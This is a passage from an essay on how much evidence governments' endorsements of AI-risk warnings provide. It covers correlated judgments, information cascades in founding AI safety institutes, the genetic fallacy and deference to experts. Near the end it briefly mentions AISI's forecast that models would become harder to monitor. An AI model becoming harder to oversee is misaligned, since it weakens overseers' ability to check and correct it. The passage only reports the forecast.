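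The formula also leaves out several things. It assumes the same correlation between every pair of governments, although Norway and Finland are surely closer to each other than either is to Bahrain. It gives a government with a hundred AI specialists the same weight as one with none, and it does not account for courtesy. Most importantly, it covers random errors but not a bias that all the governments share. If the tests they all rely on exaggerate how much a model helps with biological weapons, the average estimate will be too high by the same amount however many governments contribute to it.

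In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) compared experts' forecasts with what later happened and concluded that how closely the experts on a panel agreed did not predict how well the panel performed.

Starting from premises they consider more realistic than Condorcet's, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved that large crowds "are fallible but better than small groups". Extra governments can therefore still add evidence, but only up to a limit.

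### Institutes founded one after another

When governments act in sequence and can see what earlier ones did, their decisions can stop adding evidence even if none of them wants to conform. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes people who decide in turn whether to adopt something. Each has some private evidence and sees what earlier people chose, but not why.

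Suppose that governments are deciding whether to found an AI safety institute, and that each will do so if it thinks the danger is more likely than not to be serious. They all start at even odds, and each makes a private finding that is right 70 percent of the time. The first government finds cause for alarm and founds an institute. The second does the same. Anyone watching can work out that both had alarming findings, because a second government with a reassuring one would have faced evenly balanced evidence and, by assumption, followed its own. The third government has a reassuring finding. Its odds that the danger is serious are:

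(0.7/0.3) × (0.7/0.3) × (0.3/0.7) ≈ 2.3 to 1

That is a probability of 70 percent, so the third government founds an institute despite its own evidence. It would also have founded one after an alarming finding, so the fourth government learns nothing from its decision. The fourth and all later governments are in the same position as the third, a pattern called an information cascade. Ten institutes therefore have a combined ratio of (0.7/0.3)², or 5.4, the same as the first two alone. Ten independent decisions would have had a ratio of about 4,800. With findings of this quality, about one cascade in six leads to the wrong answer.

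All the governments in this example behave sensibly. The third is right to think that two findings outweigh one. But it keeps its reassuring evidence to itself, and later governments would have made better decisions if they had seen it.

The cascade model fits the founding of institutes much better than it fits the Bletchley Declaration. Governments founded institutes one after another and could see what the others had done, but they all signed the declaration on the same day. Something like a cascade may have happened in private during October 2023, as British officials told each government who had already agreed, but the signing date is not evidence either way. The September 2026 call falls in between, because several countries joined after the first names were published.

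The model doesn't fit even institutes perfectly. In the model, everyone also sees who decided against adopting, whereas a government that considers an institute and drops the idea seldom announces it. Governments also wanted institutes for reasons other than alarm, including a seat in the international network, so the first two institutes were weaker evidence than a finding that is right 70 percent of the time.

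Cascades are also easy to break, because later members rely on only a small amount of evidence. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues point out that even fairly imprecise public news can dislodge a long-standing cascade. They contrast this with a situation in which people can see their predecessors' evidence as well as their actions, so knowledge keeps accumulating and people eventually settle on the right answer. An institute that publishes its test results moves governments towards that situation. A country that reads AISI's results can respond to the evidence itself instead of guessing what Britain knew when it founded the institute.

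### Copied beliefs can still be true

The fact that governments copied a warning is not a reason to think it is false. Rejecting a claim because of how people came to believe it is called the genetic fallacy. Most people who correctly believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never read a study of it, and learned it from doctors, teachers or cigarette packets.

A copied signature has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change anyone's confidence in either direction. Suppose a person went from 10 percent to 99.8 percent because of 29 apparently independent signatures, and then learned that 28 of the governments had copied Britain. That person should drop to 13 percent, the level Britain's signature alone supports, but has no reason to go below 10 percent. Goldman notes that followers who believe exactly what their leader believes are exactly as reliable as the leader.

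A government that defers to others can still provide useful evidence, depending on its source. Suppose that a group of experts would issue a warning 90 percent of the time if the risk were serious and 10 percent of the time if it were not. Their warning has a likelihood ratio of 9, which makes it stronger evidence than the combined judgments of seven independent governments with ratios of 1.33 each. If 29 governments pass that warning on, together they provide evidence with a ratio of 9. If they had all copied one ordinary government instead, the ratio would be only 1.33. Officials who know little about AI may serve the public better by deferring to such experts than by forming their own amateur opinion.

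But a person who has already heard the experts' warning should not count it again when governments repeat it. This is the main way endorsements mislead careful readers. Someone who is persuaded by Bengio, and then becomes more confident because 29 governments agree with him, may be counting his judgment thirty times.

A government that defers to experts can still add evidence by choosing them well. *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), a philosophy paper on outside opinions, distinguishes experts who deserve complete deference from "fakes and fools", who deserve none, with most advisers somewhere in between. A government that can tell them apart is more likely to pass on a true warning than a false one, so its endorsement is further evidence (a likelihood ratio above 1) even for people who know what the experts said. Governments also have advantages in making this choice, such as being able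 to question executives in private or compare a company's account with secret intelligence. Each extra government adds less if they all choose the same experts for the same reasons.

Goldman lists five things a layperson can use to choose between experts: their arguments, whether other experts agree, their credentials, their interests and their past record. To show how much interests can matter, Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI company's warning is harder to weigh because the company has mixed motives.

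Goldman thinks experts' track records may be the best guide, since a layperson who could not have made a prediction can often see later whether it came true. No expert has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, because none has happened. Governments can still check predictions about what AI systems will be able to do. For example, AISI's forecast that models would become harder to monitor has been right so far. But AISI both made and checked that forecast, so other governments would learn more by repeating some of the tests. A good record on such predictions is a stronger reason to trust a forecaster about the next generation of models than about whether one of them will cause a disaster.
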